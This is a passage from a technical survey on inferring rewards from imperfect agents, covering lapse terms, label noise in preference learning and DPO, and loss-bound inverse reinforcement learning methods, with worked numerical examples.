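This assumes that the observer knows the reward gaps between actions. With a fully flexible reward and one environment, the observer cannot determine λ from the agent's behavior. Suppose the epsilon-greedy robot has four actions and ε = 0.1. For any λ below 0.1, the observer can subtract λ/4 from each action's probability, rescale the results to sum to 1, and find a reward that produces them under softmax. The inferred gap between the best action and each of the others is 3.61/β at λ = 0, 4.29/β at λ = 0.05 and 5.89/β at λ = 0.09. All three rewards fit perfectly and identify the best action, so Skalse and Abate's argument for softmax extends to the mixture as long as λ is below ε. But adding lapses does not recover the true gaps. To do that, the observer needs either a restricted set of rewards or several environments. If the agent's code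 gives ε, it is better to set λ to that value than to estimate it.

### Random answers in preference data

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the same adjustment for people who judge behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. They fitted a reward function to the answers using a softmax over the clips' total rewards, but assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. They argued that human raters have a constant chance of error, which does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better. With two options, this assumption caps the penalty at ln 20, or 3.0 nats, per answer.

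Christiano and colleagues report that their changes to the basic method helped in early experiments. However, they did not remove the 10% assumption when they removed other components one at a time to see which mattered, so the paper has no measurement of its effect.

Later work usually describes noise as flipped labels. With two options, flipping the answer with some probability is the same as lapsing to a random answer twice as often, since half of all random answers match the original answer by chance. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates teachers who choose by softmax and then flips their answers at a fixed rate, which is equivalent to mixing softmax with uniform lapses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping the labels of a fixed share of pairs as a standard test protocol.

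Much of this work concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of a two-option softmax. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares ways to correct this loss for flipped labels. Suppose everyone prefers the first of two answers, but 10% of the labels are flipped. Given enough data, plain DPO estimates that people prefer the first answer 90% of the time. A common remedy, conservative DPO, trains on a weighted average of the losses for the label and its opposite. Its estimate is 82%, which is further from the truth. The paper's method instead subtracts a share of the opposite label's loss and rescales, so that the loss equals the noise-free loss on average. This gives an estimate of 100%. In experiments on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's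 helpful-harmless dataset, the method outperformed both plain and conservative DPO.

They also considered the mixture likelihood but set it aside because its average value under noise differs from the noise-free loss. That is true, but a biased loss need not give a biased estimate. If the flip rate is correct, maximising the mixture likelihood also leads to 100%.

The corrected loss and the mixture treat a single bad label differently. At a flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss gives a gross outlier 1.125 times the pull it has in plain DPO, and other pairs have to cancel the error. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that DPO and several robust versions of it, including the corrected loss, are not "redescending", a statistical term for methods in which an extreme enough outlier has no influence. Their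 list does not include the mixture likelihood, whose weight w does go to zero. Their own method achieves the same effect by multiplying each pair's pull by the model's probability for the label, raised to a fixed power.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most of the noise in real data, but Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25% of the labels in the helpful-harmless dataset are inconsistent. Moderate noise seems to do limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's score on a standard benchmark fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the training labels were random, and to 0.757 when half were.

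The damage from wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall on as well as how many there are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels from a two-option softmax, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the trend found without noise persisted with a slightly looser fit. Softmax noise mostly changes labels on nearly tied pairs. Uniform flips change labels on clear-cut pairs just as often as on close ones, and a lapse term is meant to account for the errors on clear-cut pairs.

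### A separate reliability for each action

With a single λ, every action has the same prior probability of being a lapse. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) instead gives each action its own reliability. The method is meant for data in which most demonstrations are nearly optimal and a few are badly wrong, such as taxi routes, where some drivers are inexperienced or take detours to raise the fare.

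Reliability in their model is an inverse temperature between 0 and 1. At 1, the action follows Ramachandran and Amir's softmax likelihood, and at 0 it is uniformly random. They write reliability as exp(−z²) and give z a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero favours full reliability and whose heavy tails allow a few actions to be almost completely unreliable. For an action that loses a large value g, the penalty grows roughly like the square root of ln g under the Laplace prior and like ln g under a thinner-tailed Gaussian prior. Under softmax it grows like g itself.

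They fit the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

- Given the current reward, estimate how reliable each action is.
- Given those reliabilities, re-estimate the reward, with less reliable actions counting for less.

The first step has no exact solution, so they approximate it by sampling, which usually converged in fewer than ten rounds. The expected reliability plays the same role as w in the mixture, where a one-line formula gives w.

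Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on grid worlds with random costs. They made 10% of the simulated trajectories anomalous, with an average reliability of 0.1, and gave the rest an average of 0.9. They compared the Laplace version of their model with a version that used the Gaussian prior and with plain Bayesian IRL. The Laplace version recovered the rewards with the lowest error, and it was the most accurate at ranking the actions in each state and identifying the anomalous trajectories. Plain Bayesian IRL did poorly on every measure.

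These results provide less evidence about epsilon-greedy agents than they might seem to. The simulated agents all followed softmax, at varying temperatures, so even an unreliable agent was somewhat less likely to make the worse mistakes. All the actions in a trajectory also shared one reliability, which let the observer pool evidence about it. An epsilon-greedy agent spreads its random moves evenly over all its trajectories, so no group of trajectories is less reliable than the rest. The researchers also tuned two settings of their model carefully beforehand.

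Their second test used over 3,000 taxi trajectories from a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Most of the training trips had passengers, and 10% were either empty taxis or obvious detours that people had labelled. Nobody knows how strongly drivers prefer to avoid each road, so the researchers measured how well each model predicted held-out trips with passengers. The Laplace version predicted them best, and it also detected empty taxis best on data from four different days. Detection got worse when they made the prior much less tolerant of unreliable actions.

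### Models with exact zeros

A floor on action probabilities matters most when the rest of the model gives some actions zero probability. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use logs of language-model agents setting up cloud servers to infer which steps of a task must come before others. For example, an agent has to create a private network before adding a switch or a security group, but it can add those two in either order.

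For each candidate set of ordering rules, their model finds the steps whose prerequisites are complete and chooses among them by softmax, favouring steps that unlock more later work. Any other step has probability zero, so one entry logged out of order would permanently eliminate the true rules. To prevent this, they add a uniform floor over all remaining steps. In their worked example, an agent with two steps left takes the forbidden one. With a slip rate (equivalent to λ) of 0.01, that step has a probability of 0.005 and lowers the log-likelihood by 5.3 nats.

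Li and colleagues fixed the slip rate in advance and tested how much the choice mattered on six cloud tasks. Their accuracy score combines missed and invented dependencies and has a maximum of 1. When the logs showed at least 90% of the interchangeable pairs of steps in both orders, the score stayed between 0.940 and 0.955 for slip rates from 0.005 to 0.05. When the logs showed only 60% of the pairs in both orders, the score rose from 0.544 to 0.621 as the slip rate increased. The variety of the logs therefore mattered far more than the slip rate. But Li and colleagues varied only the rate that the model assumed, and the extra logs they generated for these tests were all valid orders. The experiment is good evidence that including a slip rate does little harm when it isn't needed, but weak evidence that it lets the model cope with real slips.

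Exact zeros also appear in a family of alternatives to softmax. Maximum causal entropy leads to softmax because of the particular measure of randomness it maximises, Shannon entropy. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (2018), replace it with a form of Tsallis entropy, which in each state is half of one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. The resulting policy, sparsemax, is

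π(a | s) = max(βQ(s,a) − τ, 0)

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. As with maximum causal entropy, the values here allow for the agent's later randomness. With three actions worth 10, 9 and 0 and β = 0.5, sparsemax gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and softmax gives 0.620, 0.376 and 0.004. With two actions, the worse one has probability zero once the gap reaches 1/β.

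Lee and colleagues wanted to stop softmax from spreading probability over many bad actions, while still allowing several good ones. Their method imitated simulated experts better than existing methods did, but they did not test whether it recovers the experts' goals. They also proved that sparsemax minimises the worst-case Brier score, a squared error that gives even a confident wrong prediction a limited penalty, whereas the penalty under likelihood has no limit. An observer who used sparsemax alone for an epsilon-greedy agent would reject the true reward at the first bad random move, just as one who assumed exact optimality would.

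Sparsemax with a floor suits an epsilon-greedy agent. Once the best action leads by at least 1/β, it has probability 1 − λ + λ/|A| and every other action has λ/|A|, so the model matches epsilon-greedy exactly with a finite β. The drawback is that the likelihood is then flat, so gradient methods get no direction from those states. Softmax with a floor nearly always provides a gradient there, though it may be small.

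### Can lapses explain away a goal?

The main objection to a lapse term is that it lets the observer label any action that makes no sense under the agent's supposed goal a lapse. The observer then keeps the goal, even though the action may have been the best evidence that the goal was wrong.

It is true that the mixture limits what one action can prove. Between any two goals, a single action can shift the odds by a factor of at most

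1 + |A|(1 − λ)/λ

which is 37 with four actions and λ = 0.1. Suppose a robot that seems to want only to go forward passes a switch once and presses it. An observer who gave a desire to press the switch a prior probability of one in a thousand should now give it about 3.6%. That is the right answer if the robot is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, because its random number generator would press the switch on one visit in 40. It is the wrong answer for a robot that never explores. Such a robot has no lapses, so the observer should set λ to zero, or close to it to allow for errors in the log.

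Repeated actions are much harder to dismiss as lapses, because each one lowers the log-likelihood of the supposed goal by up to 3.61 nats more than that of a goal that makes the action best. If the robot passes the switch 20 times and presses it 19 times, the net evidence that it wants to press the switch is 65 nats.

The danger is greater when the right goal is not among the candidates. Suppose those 20 visits are part of a record of 1,000 moves, and the observer considers only rewards for going forward. The observer must then treat the presses as lapses, but this raises the best estimate of λ only from 0.10 to about 0.12, which is unlikely to look suspicious. The observer can detect the problem by checking where the lapses occur. A lapse rate of 0.12 predicts 0.6 presses in 20 visits, and the record has 19. Random picks are also spread evenly over the actions, so ten lapses in one state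 would all fall on the same one of the three inferior actions only about once in 20,000 times.

The taxi data show why this check is worth making. The empty taxis that Zheng and colleagues treated as anomalous had drivers who were looking for passengers, a different but sensible goal. Discarding those taxis was right for learning what drivers with passengers want, but an observer who wanted to know what taxi drivers want in general would have lost relevant data. Fujisawa and colleagues state that their method for detecting bad labels assumes the true model gives such labels a negligible probability. But the observer has only an estimated model, and if the estimate is wrong, the labels it gives negligible probability may be the correct ones.

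## The case for bounding the agent's total loss

An observer who uses a lapse term has to judge whether the agent meant each action. Bounding the agent's total loss avoids that judgment. The observer assumes only that the agent's policy as a whole earns almost as much as the best possible policy, and keeps every reward function under which this is true. The agent's mistakes may be random or systematic, provided their combined loss stays within the bound.

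That limit is the loss tolerance δ, the most value a policy can lose relative to the optimum and still count as near-optimal. Many papers write it as ε, but it has little in common with the exploration rate, which is a probability that a programmer sets. The loss tolerance is an amount of reward, so its proper size depends on the agent's reward function.

A bound on total loss handles a case that the epsilon-greedy likelihood got wrong. In the earlier record of 20 moves, that likelihood was higher for a rival goal than for the true one because it depends on the number of mistakes, not their size. The agent's total loss is 0.12 under the true goal and 1,000 under the rival, so almost any sensible tolerance keeps the true goal and rejects the rival.

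### From exploration rate to loss tolerance

If an epsilon-greedy agent's greedy choices are right, its exploration rate limits its loss. Each action costs the agent its action gap, which is zero for the best action. The total loss from a state s is the discounted sum of the gaps along the agent's path:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = E[ gap(s₀,a₀) + γ gap(s₁,a₁) + γ² gap(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where V*(s) is the total discounted reward expected from s = s₀ under optimal play, and V^π(s) is the same quantity under the agent's policy. At each step, the agent takes any given inferior action with probability ε/|A|, and there are at most |A| − 1 such actions. If no gap is larger than G, a step costs at most ε(1 − 1/|A|)G on average. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so

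loss ≤ ε(1 − 1/|A|) × G / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1, four actions, a largest gap of 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 7.5. An observer who confused ε with this bound and set δ to 0.1 would be too strict by a factor of 75.

The agent's loss reaches the bound only if every mistake reduces the return by the full G. In the five-cell maze with the goal at R, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the largest gap is 0.19 and the bound is 0.14. The agent's actual loss is at most 0.031, when it starts at the far end, L, because most mistakes in this maze reduce the return by less than G and the episode soon ends.

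The harder problem is that G depends on the reward the observer is trying to infer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, but a single gap can also be as large as 100. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the bound is below 100 only if the largest gap is below 13.3. An observer who knows the exploration rate but nothing about the size of the gaps may therefore have no usable bound.

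The robot on the ledge is an example of what can go wrong with a bad choice of tolerance. With γ = 0.9, its random moves lose a total of 25.5 under the true reward, 0.75 under the reward that does not penalise falling, and 0 under a reward that is indifferent to everything. A tolerance of 10 would reject the true reward and keep both false ones. Softmax at a fixed β also penalises a candidate reward for any value the agent seems to lose, but unlike a loss bound, it includes a second term, the logarithm of the sum in its denominator, that penalises indifference.

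Fixing the scale helps a good deal. If the observer divides each candidate reward by its largest gap, G is 1 for all of them, and δ = 0.75 is large enough for any reward under which the robot's greedy action is best. Under the true reward, the robot then loses only 0.255, because waiting and going back lose very little compared with falling. Under indifference, the robot still loses nothing, and that reward cannot be rescaled because its largest gap is zero.

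### A prior on how good the policy is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, based a full Bayesian method on near-optimality. They considered it "awkward and hard to justify" to specify a parametric form for the policy, such as softmax, and more natural to state a prior belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is.

Their method separates what the agent does from why it does it:

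1. The observer puts a prior on policies and updates it on the recorded actions. This step involves no reward. The observer then draws K policies from the resulting posterior.
2. The observer chooses a prior on δ. With an exponential prior, for example, the probability that the policy is within δ of optimal is 1 − exp(−cδ), where a larger c expresses more faith in the demonstrator.
3. For each sampled policy and each candidate reward, the observer computes how much the policy loses under that reward from the worst starting state. These numbers form a loss matrix with K rows and one column per reward.
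4. For any given δ, the rewards under which a policy loses less than δ share the probability in proportion to their prior weights. The observer averages the shares over δ and over the sampled policies.

The average over δ reduces to a finite sum because the set of admissible rewards changes only when δ passes an entry of the loss matrix.

Suppose the observer gives the three candidate rewards equal weight, uses an exponential prior with c = 1, and has watched the robot for so long that every sampled policy matches the robot's real one. The rescaled losses are 0 for indifference, 0.255 for the true reward and 0.75 for the reward that does not penalise falling.

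| Range of δ | Prior probability | Rewards that share it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.255 | 0.225 | Indifference |
| 0.255 to 0.75 | 0.303 | Indifference, true reward |
| Above 0.75 | 0.472 | All three |

Indifference has a probability of 0.53, the true reward 0.31 and the remaining one 0.16. Indifference is the most probable because it belongs to every set. More data would not change these figures, because each further action here only makes the observer surer of the policy, whereas in the likelihood methods it adds evidence about the reward. Once the policy is known, the prior on δ and the choice of candidates determine the probabilities.

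Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf dealt with scale by using a prior that divides a total reward of 1 among the states. If rewards can vary continuously, an exactly even division has probability zero. Nearly even divisions are still possible, however, and any policy loses very little under them.

They also proved a bound on the sampling error. For a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated value function is at most

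(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, the bound is 0.70, on values that can reach 20. It covers the error from averaging over K policies instead of the whole posterior. It does not limit the distance between the posterior and the agent's true reward, which depends on the priors. For infinite sets of rewards, they give an algorithm but no bound.

### The chain experiment

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the method on a demonstrator similar to the agents discussed here, a reinforcement learner that explored epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.01 in a five-state chain with γ = 0.95. They inferred a reward from its moves, computed the best policy for that reward, and measured how much that policy lost under the true reward. They compared this loss with that of an imitator that copies the demonstrator's observed behaviour, and with that of a version of their own approach that uses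 a softmax policy with unknown β.

The near-optimality method did consistently better than the imitator, although the record was long enough for the imitator to do rather well. The softmax version converged slowly. The two versions used different samplers, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf attribute the result to the sampler, so it is not clear evidence against softmax for epsilon-greedy agents.

The softmax version draws rewards and values of β from the prior, then weights each draw by its likelihood. With a long record, this wastes nearly all the draws. If one draw fits a record of 1,000 moves better than another by only 0.02 nats per move, its weight is almost 500 million times as large, so the estimate may rest on a single draw. The near-optimality version draws policies from a posterior that already reflects the data, so every draw is useful.

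*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), a companion paper by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, shows that softmax inference works well with a better sampler. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a new reward and β at each step and tends to stay where the likelihood is high. On random environments and random mazes, 10,000 steps were enough. The policies computed from the inferred rewards consistently beat the demonstrator's policy, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. But all the demonstrators in those tests followed softmax, so the noise model was correct.

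Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tried Metropolis–Hastings for the softmax version on the chain, where it worked slightly better than simple sampling from the prior. But they compared softmax with the near-optimality method only under simple Monte Carlo sampling, so neither paper shows how the two methods compare when both have an efficient sampler. The noise model probably contributed little to the gap in the chain experiment, though the small gain from the better sampler leaves some doubt. With ε = 0.01, at most ten moves in 1,000 are random, and a softmax with a free β can usually fit so few, provided none is disastrous. The demonstrator was also still learning, so some of its early mistakes came from poor estimates, which neither softmax nor a constant exploration rate describes. The experiment still shows that an observer can infer a useful reward from such an agent without modelling its mistakes.

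### Scoring a reward by the agent's loss

Recent work has mostly dropped the prior and instead studied the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal or loses no more than a stated amount. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) showed in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this set is a poor target in large environments.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses an example in its proof. In each state, the demonstrator chooses once between two actions. The first has reward θ, which is the same in every state, and the second has reward 0. If the demonstrator picks the first action in all of a million states, any θ of zero or more makes it optimal. If it picks the second action in just one of them, only θ = 0 does. The observer therefore can't determine the set of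 rewards that make the demonstrator optimal without checking every state, even if rewards and transitions are assumed to be linear in known features. The follow-up extends the result to demonstrators that are only near-optimal.

The loss itself hardly changes in this example. If all starting states are equally likely and θ = 1, the single exception costs the demonstrator one millionth. Lazzati and colleagues therefore score each reward by the demonstrator's loss under it, and accept the reward if the score is below a threshold:

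score(r) = best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r

Their example is a person who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup, whose true values are 1, 0.99 and −1. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 scores 0.01, while one that gives both sweets −1 and the soup 1 scores 2. Requiring exact optimality would rule out both, although the first is almost right. But a reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 also scores 0.01, despite being badly wrong about the soup. The score measures only how good the chosen action is, because the choice reveals nothing else.

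The guarantee is that an observer who has demonstrations and can explore the environment can estimate these scores for all candidate rewards to within a chosen margin, with a chosen probability. In environments with the linear structure, the amount of data needed does not depend on the number of states. The observer may misclassify rewards whose scores lie within the margin of the threshold. The 2024 paper contains no experiments.

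For demonstrators known to be imperfect, the 2025 version assumes that the demonstrator's true loss lies between L and U, and scores a reward by how far the demonstrator's loss under it falls outside that range. A lower limit above zero is useful because it excludes rewards that make all actions equally good. On the ledge, every reward with a largest gap of 1 and the right best action implies a loss of at least 0.25, because at least one of the three inferior actions loses 1 and the robot takes that action on one step in 40. An observer who knows ε can therefore use the range from 0.25 to 0.75. A lower limit is harder to find in environments with many states, because the serious mistakes may be possible only in states the agent rarely visits.

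Lazzati and colleagues also prove that nobody can estimate the score from a fixed record, however long, that leaves some actions untried, because the best possible return depends on where those actions would have led. They propose best-case and worst-case scores for such records. An epsilon-greedy agent's exploration helps the observer because the agent eventually tries every action in every state it reaches. The problem disappears if the observer has a simulator of the environment, as is common for trained agents.

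### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Many rewards are consistent with a single loss bound, but several demonstrators with the same goal can narrow them down. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones. The observer knows an upper limit on each worse one's loss. The optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best. Each of the others limits how bad the remaining actions can be, because the discounted sum of its action gaps cannot exceed its loss limit.

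An observer who can switch a trained agent's exploration off and on has such a pair of demonstrators, if the greedy version is optimal. On the ledge with γ = 0.9, suppose the observer knows that the robot loses at most 30 in total by exploring. The three gaps then add up to at most 120, so the robot cannot lose more than 120 by falling. This information about magnitudes comes entirely from the stated limit of 30, since the robot's behaviour in a single environment does not reveal magnitudes under any noise model. Poiani and colleagues note that a limit of 1/(1 − γ) or more adds no information when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

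In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer declare a loss limit for each demonstrator and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. To fix the scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. They measure losses per step, as a discounted average.

If the declared limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards, and it never removes one the observer is looking for. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than α/n, where α is the share of its time spent on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and n is the number of pairs already visited. This condition doesn't help with epsilon-greedy agents in the same environment, because the first one eventually visits every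 pair it can reach, so α is zero for any later agent that starts from the same place. A later agent may still shrink the set, but only by visiting the same pairs in different proportions.

They also bound how badly the truly optimal policy can do under any reward that remains. One bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small loss limit. The other can be small without a good demonstrator, but only if, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly tight loss limit and would exceed it if that reward were true.

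In the main test, agents crossed a grid of 400 cells with 20 hidden portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The optimal policy lost 0.389 on average under the inferred reward with one demonstrator, and 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, the loss only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method rewarded the detours that most of the demonstrators took. In a second test, five demonstrators for a small language model each knew how to call one of five arithmetic tools. The inferred preferences ranked a fully correct answer above one with a mistake 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A constant reward would have scored 50%.

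These demonstrators made systematic mistakes out of ignorance, and a loss bound suits such mistakes better than any model of independent random errors. The results are weaker evidence about agents whose mistakes are randomly generated, since random moves do not consistently follow one wrong route. Kim and colleagues also fixed β at 1 for the maximum-entropy method in the grid test instead of fitting it, which may have understated that method's performance.

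### Choosing one reward from the set

Predicting the agent's behavior in a new environment usually requires a single reward. A constant reward is always a candidate, because it makes every policy optimal. Fixing the total of the rewards only sets the constant to a small value, so a constant reward is still possible. Kim and colleagues warn that a standard solver may return exactly this reward.

Their remedy is to choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy, such as random play, by the widest margin. The constant reward gives a margin of zero, so the observer avoids it whenever another admissible reward gives a larger one. But on the ledge, if the declared limit is at least 0.075 per step, the reward with the widest margin is 1 for going forward and 0 for everything else. It makes all three mistakes equally bad, as does the reward that softmax recovers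 from the same robot.

A tighter limit does not solve this. The true reward, rescaled to be non-negative and add up to 1, implies a loss of about 0.0086 per step. If the observer sets the limit to exactly that value, going forward gets a reward of 0.336, which is correct. But the observer may divide the remaining 0.664 among the other three actions in any way that gives none of them more than 0.336. The true reward fits, but so do an equal split and a reward under which waiting is the disaster and falling is nearly harmless. The bound limits only the total loss from the random moves, and the robot makes all three mistakes equally often, so the observer cannot tell from the bound which mistake causes most of the loss.

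Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the average of the admissible rewards instead. Since the set is unbounded, they first have to restrict it. The usual restriction, which weights all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, turns out to favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They limit the values and action gaps that a reward produces instead, which removes this bias and gives the average a simple formula. For a deterministic optimal demonstrator it is, up to scale,

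- 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in each state it visits,
- 0 for the other actions in those states,
- 1/|A| for every action in the states it never visits.

With enough demonstrations, the observer recovers this average exactly with high probability. If the demonstrator was optimal, planning with this average in the original environment yields a policy that is optimal under the true reward. The observer must specify in advance whether the demonstrator is optimal, follows maximum causal entropy or follows softmax over Q*. The formulas do not cover demonstrators that are merely near-optimal.

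Before applying the formula for optimal demonstrators to an epsilon-greedy record, an observer has to keep only the most frequent action in each state. The formula gives a reward of 1 to every action that occurs in a state, however rarely. In the 40-step record from the ledge, all four actions occur, so without this step they would all get 1 and the result would be the constant reward. With it, the formula again yields the reward that makes all mistakes equally bad.

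### Where the tolerance comes from

All the methods for imperfect demonstrators need a number that can't be inferred from the agent's actions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf put a prior on it, and the ledge example shows how directly that prior determines the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it while checking how well the inferred reward performs on held-out tests. That works for someone who is training a new system and can recognise good performance, but it is less helpful for finding out what an existing agent is trying to achieve.

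Lazzati and colleagues point out that the reward sets are nested and grow with the tolerance until they contain every reward. A tolerance that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large, because it can exclude the true reward without any warning. The set never becomes empty to reveal the error, because the constant reward satisfies every upper limit. If the observer also imposes a lower limit on the loss, the set may turn out to be empty.

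If the observer knows ε, it can scale every reward to a largest gap of 1 and then set the tolerance by the formula above. On the ledge, this tolerance keeps the true reward, but it also keeps rewards under which waiting is better than going forward by up to 5% of the largest gap. The true difference between the two actions is only 1% of the largest gap, so the observer cannot tell which the robot prefers. It can tell easily with the epsilon-greedy likelihood, because the robot went forward 37 times and waited once, which amounts to 130 nats in favour of going forward.

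The observer can do better by giving each candidate reward its own tolerance, equal to what an epsilon-greedy agent with that reward and the known ε would lose. Under the true reward, the robot's actual loss matches the tolerance. Under any reward that makes waiting even slightly better than going forward, the robot loses more than the tolerance, and the observer can reject that reward, given enough data to estimate the losses precisely. But setting these tolerances requires assuming the agent's exact action rule, which the approach was meant to avoid, and an observer willing to assume it could use the epsilon-greedy likelihood from the start.

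The loss bound makes more sense when the observer knows how well the agent performs but not how it chooses. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team whose drivers range from amateurs to professionals. The team could estimate from lap times how far an amateur falls short, without any theory of how amateurs go wrong. But this estimate gives the right tolerance only if the drivers' goal is to minimize lap time. The guarantees for no-regret learners also depend on knowing a limit on the total reward the learner misses.

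## Where a trained agent's mistakes come from

Unlike a loss bound, a likelihood requires an assumption about why the agent makes mistakes. Under both the epsilon-greedy and softmax likelihoods, each mistake is independent of the last, so neither allows for settled mistakes, in which the agent takes the same wrong action every time it reaches a state. Q-learning agents make random mistakes, mistakes whose probability depends on the action values, and settled mistakes. The mix depends on the exploration rate, the learning rule and whether the network is still training.

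### Random moves by design

The share of random moves in a record depends on the agent's version and on whether it was training. According to *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to the DQN, the original agent reached its final rate of 0.1 after four million frames, and later variants went down to 0.01. Evaluation rates have fallen too. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) evaluates agents at ε = 0.05 when it follows the DQN settings of 2015, and at 0.001 when it compares them with Rainbow. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such agents, also evaluates Rainbow at 0.001 by default.

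Researchers often cut an Atari game off after 30 minutes, or about 27,000 decisions. In that time, an agent makes about 1,350 random picks at the older evaluation rate and 27 at the newer one. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evaluation now usually uses a small ε or a fully greedy policy, depending on the benchmark. A mistake in a recent evaluation record is therefore much less likely to be a random pick than one in an old training log.

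Some agents do not use ε. The full Rainbow agent, for example, adds random noise to its network's weights and then takes the action with the highest resulting value. This noise should lead the agent to pick an action it values almost as highly as the best one more often than a disastrous one, so an observer would probably do better with a softmax likelihood than with an epsilon-greedy one.

The environment can also add mistakes that are not the agent's. *Dopamine* turns on "sticky actions" by default, so the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, whatever the agent chooses. An observer should therefore record the actions the network outputs, not the ones the game carries out.

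Large training runs often collect experience from many copies of an agent, called actors. Designers can give all the actors the same exploration rate or give each its own. If the rates differ, pooling the records distorts the evidence. For example, if two actors each choose among four actions, one with ε = 0.01 and the other with ε = 0.4, a choice by the first gives 5.98 nats of evidence for a goal that makes the chosen action best, and a choice by the second gives 1.95. An observer who pools the records and uses the average rate counts every choice as 2.80 nats.

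Exploration can also make consecutive moves depend on each other. Under ordinary ε-greedy, all sequences of random moves of a given length are equally likely, so the agent rarely gets far from its greedy path. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, had the agent repeat each random action for a random number of steps. The probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n², so about 61% of the random actions last a single step and about 6% last ten or more. They capped the length at 10,000 steps for most agents, which makes the average about six steps, so an agent with ε = 0.01 spends about 6% of its time on random moves.

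An observer who assumes independent moves would badly misread an agent that repeats a random pick for several steps. With four actions and ε = 0.01, ten steps in the same wrong direction lower the log-likelihood of the true goal by 60 nats if the observer treats each step as a separate random pick, but by about 11 nats if the observer treats them as one pick repeated ten times.

Dabney and colleagues found that repetition helped on Atari games where rewards are hard to find and did little harm on other games. They also tested an agent with eight value estimates. Each actor draws one at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, so its mistakes are consistent within an episode and can change in the next. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a fixed distribution of repetition lengths worked poorly on complex tasks, and makes the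 length depend on how new the state is. An observer of that agent would need to know which states it had already seen.

### Wrong values that look like softmax

With exploration off, an agent still errs wherever its network ranks a worse action first. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) argues that this is more likely when the action gap, the difference in value between the best two actions, is small. An Atari agent chooses an action about 15 times a second, so a single action has little effect on the score and this gap is often small. A small error in the network's estimates is then enough to reverse the ranking of the two actions.

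Errors in a network's value estimates can make an agent's choices look like softmax even though it always takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose each state has two actions, and the network's error in estimating the difference between their values is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent chooses the worse action whenever the error favours that action by more than the true difference.

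| True gap | States where the greedy choice is wrong | Error rate with exploration at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | almost none | 5.0% |

Mistakes that lose more value are rarer because the network's estimates have to be further off to cause them. If the errors in the individual values were independent and followed the extreme value distribution, the greedy choices would match softmax exactly, as in the economists' derivation. Exploration adds a constant minimum error rate, so the result is a mixture of softmax and uniform lapses. This mixture describes an epsilon-greedy agent with imperfect values reasonably well, provided that the observer sees many different states and few repeat visits.

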